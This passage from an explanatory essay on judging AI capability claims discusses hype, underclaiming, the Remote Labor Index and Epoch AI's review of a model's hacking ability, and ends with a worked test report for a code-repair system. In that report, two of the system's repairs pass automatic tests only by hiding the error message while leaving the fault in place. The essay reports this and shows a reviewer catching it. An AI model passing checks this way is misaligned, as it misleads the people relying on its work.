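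None of these writers measured whether mystery increases sales. The survey by Tully and colleagues offers mixed evidence, since people who knew less about AI were slightly keener on AI products but thought AI less capable. Salvaggio's own account also understates what the technology can do. He writes that a model's most common outputs reflect what is most common in its training data. If that were the full account, there would be no reason to expect a model to disprove a conjecture that mathematicians generally believed.

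Admitting ignorance about an AI system can also be a warning that gives people a reason to trust the system less, rather than a sales pitch meant to win their admiration. Salvaggio quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that people alarmed by how little developers understand their systems "are right to be concerned". VandeHei and Allen likewise present the lack of understanding as a danger.

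A warning about AI can be hard to distinguish from an advertisement. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI was becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences". A reader could take that as either or both. A company's actions are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI slowed its most advanced training, which was more costly than making a statement.

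An assessor can delete every sentence about mystery from an announcement and see which capability claims the remaining evidence supports. They usually don't have to determine why the writer included those sentences.

### Claiming too little

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that underclaiming is risky, though it may feel safe to people who are tired of hype. The paper also shows how researchers were doing it.

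The most common mistake is to cite an old failure as if it applied to current systems. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to a reading test. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the ordinary test but only 39 on one version with distractions. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on that version, making about half as many errors. Yet papers published in 2020 cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Studies of a model's weaknesses also take time, and in a sample of ten from a 2021 conference, none examined a model newer than summer 2019.

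Critics can also underclaim by using questions that researchers chose because a model got them wrong. Suppose a model answers 95% of 10,000 questions correctly, and someone makes a new test from the 500 it missed. The model will score about zero on that test. Such tests help developers find faults, but they are almost useless for measuring how capable the model is overall. Bowman points out that people could build a test like this on which a careful human would score zero.

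A third kind of underclaim depends on how a word is defined. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition. But the argument has no implications for how well a system will translate a letter, and other researchers cited it as if it did.

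Bowman suggests that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best current models, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He asks for this especially with failures because developers try to keep successes and remove failures in the next model, so a weakness found two years ago is more likely than a strength to have disappeared.

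Results on the Remote Labor Index show how quickly a correct statement can become an underclaim. The benchmark, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Citing 2.5% as the limit of what agents can do now understates the reported result by a factor of more than 16.

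The new figure is also easy to overstate. It doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote jobs, because most jobs involve more than finishing well-defined projects, and the mix of projects in the index may not match the work a particular employer needs. A client who gave Claude Fable 5.2 a similar project should also expect work below a professional's standard more than half the time.

The harm an underclaim does depends on the decision. A hospital that underestimates a diagnostic system may keep relying on doctors and lose some benefits. A bank that underestimates what attackers can do with AI may leave its systems unprotected. Bowman adds that critics lose credibility when they tell a company that its system doesn't work and the company can see that it does. The company may then ignore them when they rightly warn that the system is biased.

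### Separating the parts of a claim

A capability claim can be partly right. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Many people asked only whether the claim was true or hype.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on how well Mythos could find flaws in software and, separately, how well it could exploit them. Finding a flaw might mean noticing that a program mishandles very long passwords, while exploiting it means building an attack that uses it, for instance to take over the computer. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploiting flaws was real and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

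Epoch AI's separate conclusions about exploiting and discovering flaws were more useful than a single verdict. A company with known, unrepaired flaws had reason to fix them quickly, even if the model was no better at discovering new ones. Epoch AI also gave the size of the improvement in exploiting flaws, so readers didn't have to guess what "a leap" meant. It said the evidence on discovering flaws was unclear, not that there was no gain. If later evidence settles that question, the conclusion about exploiting flaws can stand.

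### A model report

Suppose a software firm wants to know whether an AI system can repair faults in its programs. The firm's engineers plant 60 new faults, ten in each of six programs, and the system repairs 42. The assessor's report might read as follows.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, written before testing | In one attempt of up to 30 minutes, without human help, the system repairs at least half of the planted faults in our Python programs of under 2,000 lines. |
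| Score | 42 of 60, or 70% (95% interval: 57% to 80%). |
| Baselines | Engineers with the same time limit repaired 48. Our old repair tool repaired 21. |
| Controls | Engineers wrote the faults after the system's training ended and kept them offline. A program that only undoes the latest edit repaired 4. A reviewer who didn't know the source read every repair that passed our automatic tests. |
| Scope | One version of the system, six programs from one firm, planted faults. We did not test other languages, larger programs or security flaws. |
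| Unexplained | We don't know how the system locates faults, or why it repaired only 3 of the 12 that involved dates. |

Writing the claim first stops the assessor from choosing a flattering standard after seeing the score. The 95% interval, calculated with the Wilson method, which works well for small samples, shows how much luck in the choice of tasks might have affected the score. The whole interval is above 50%, so the result supports the claim. If the system had repaired 36 faults, the interval would have been 47% to 71%, and the assessor couldn't have ruled out a true rate below half. The real uncertainty may be somewhat larger than the interval suggests, because ten faults in the same program are not fully independent.

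Compared with the baselines, the system's score is clearly better than the old tool's, but it is less certain how the system compares with the engineers. Suppose the engineers repaired 12 faults that the system missed, and the system repaired 6 that they missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 24% of the time. The assessor can report that the engineers did better on these tasks, but not that they are better in general.

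The controls address leaked answers and the possibility that the latest edit reveals the fault. The reviewer also lowered the score, because two of the 44 repairs that passed the automatic tests only hid the error message and left the fault in place.

The pattern with dates could matter a lot to a firm that writes calendar software. The system repaired 39 of the 48 faults that didn't involve dates, or 81%. But the assessor noticed the pattern only after looking through the failures, and some pattern will often appear there by chance. The pattern should stay in the "unexplained" row until the assessor has tried new faults that involve dates.

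Other people could describe the same results quite differently:

| Overclaimed | Fitted to the evidence | Underclaimed |
|---|---|---|
| "It can fix software." | "It repaired 42 of 60 new faults in small Python programs." | "It can't be trusted even with small programs." |
| "It matches professional engineers." | "Engineers repaired 48 of the same faults, and the difference could be chance." | "It is no substitute for a real engineer." |
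| "Nobody can explain how it does this, so it must understand code deeply." | "We don't know how it locates faults." | "It only predicts text, so it can't really debug." |

The two versions of the last claim draw opposite conclusions from how much people know about the mechanism, and neither uses the 42 repairs as evidence. The middle version doesn't specify the mechanism and bases the capability claim on the score.

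The fitted claim also lets the firm make a prediction it can check, which "it understands code deeply" does not. If the engineers plant another 200 faults of the same kind, they should expect the system to repair about 140, and anything from about 114 to 166 would be unsurprising. If it repairs 90, they would need to investigate the first test or the new faults.
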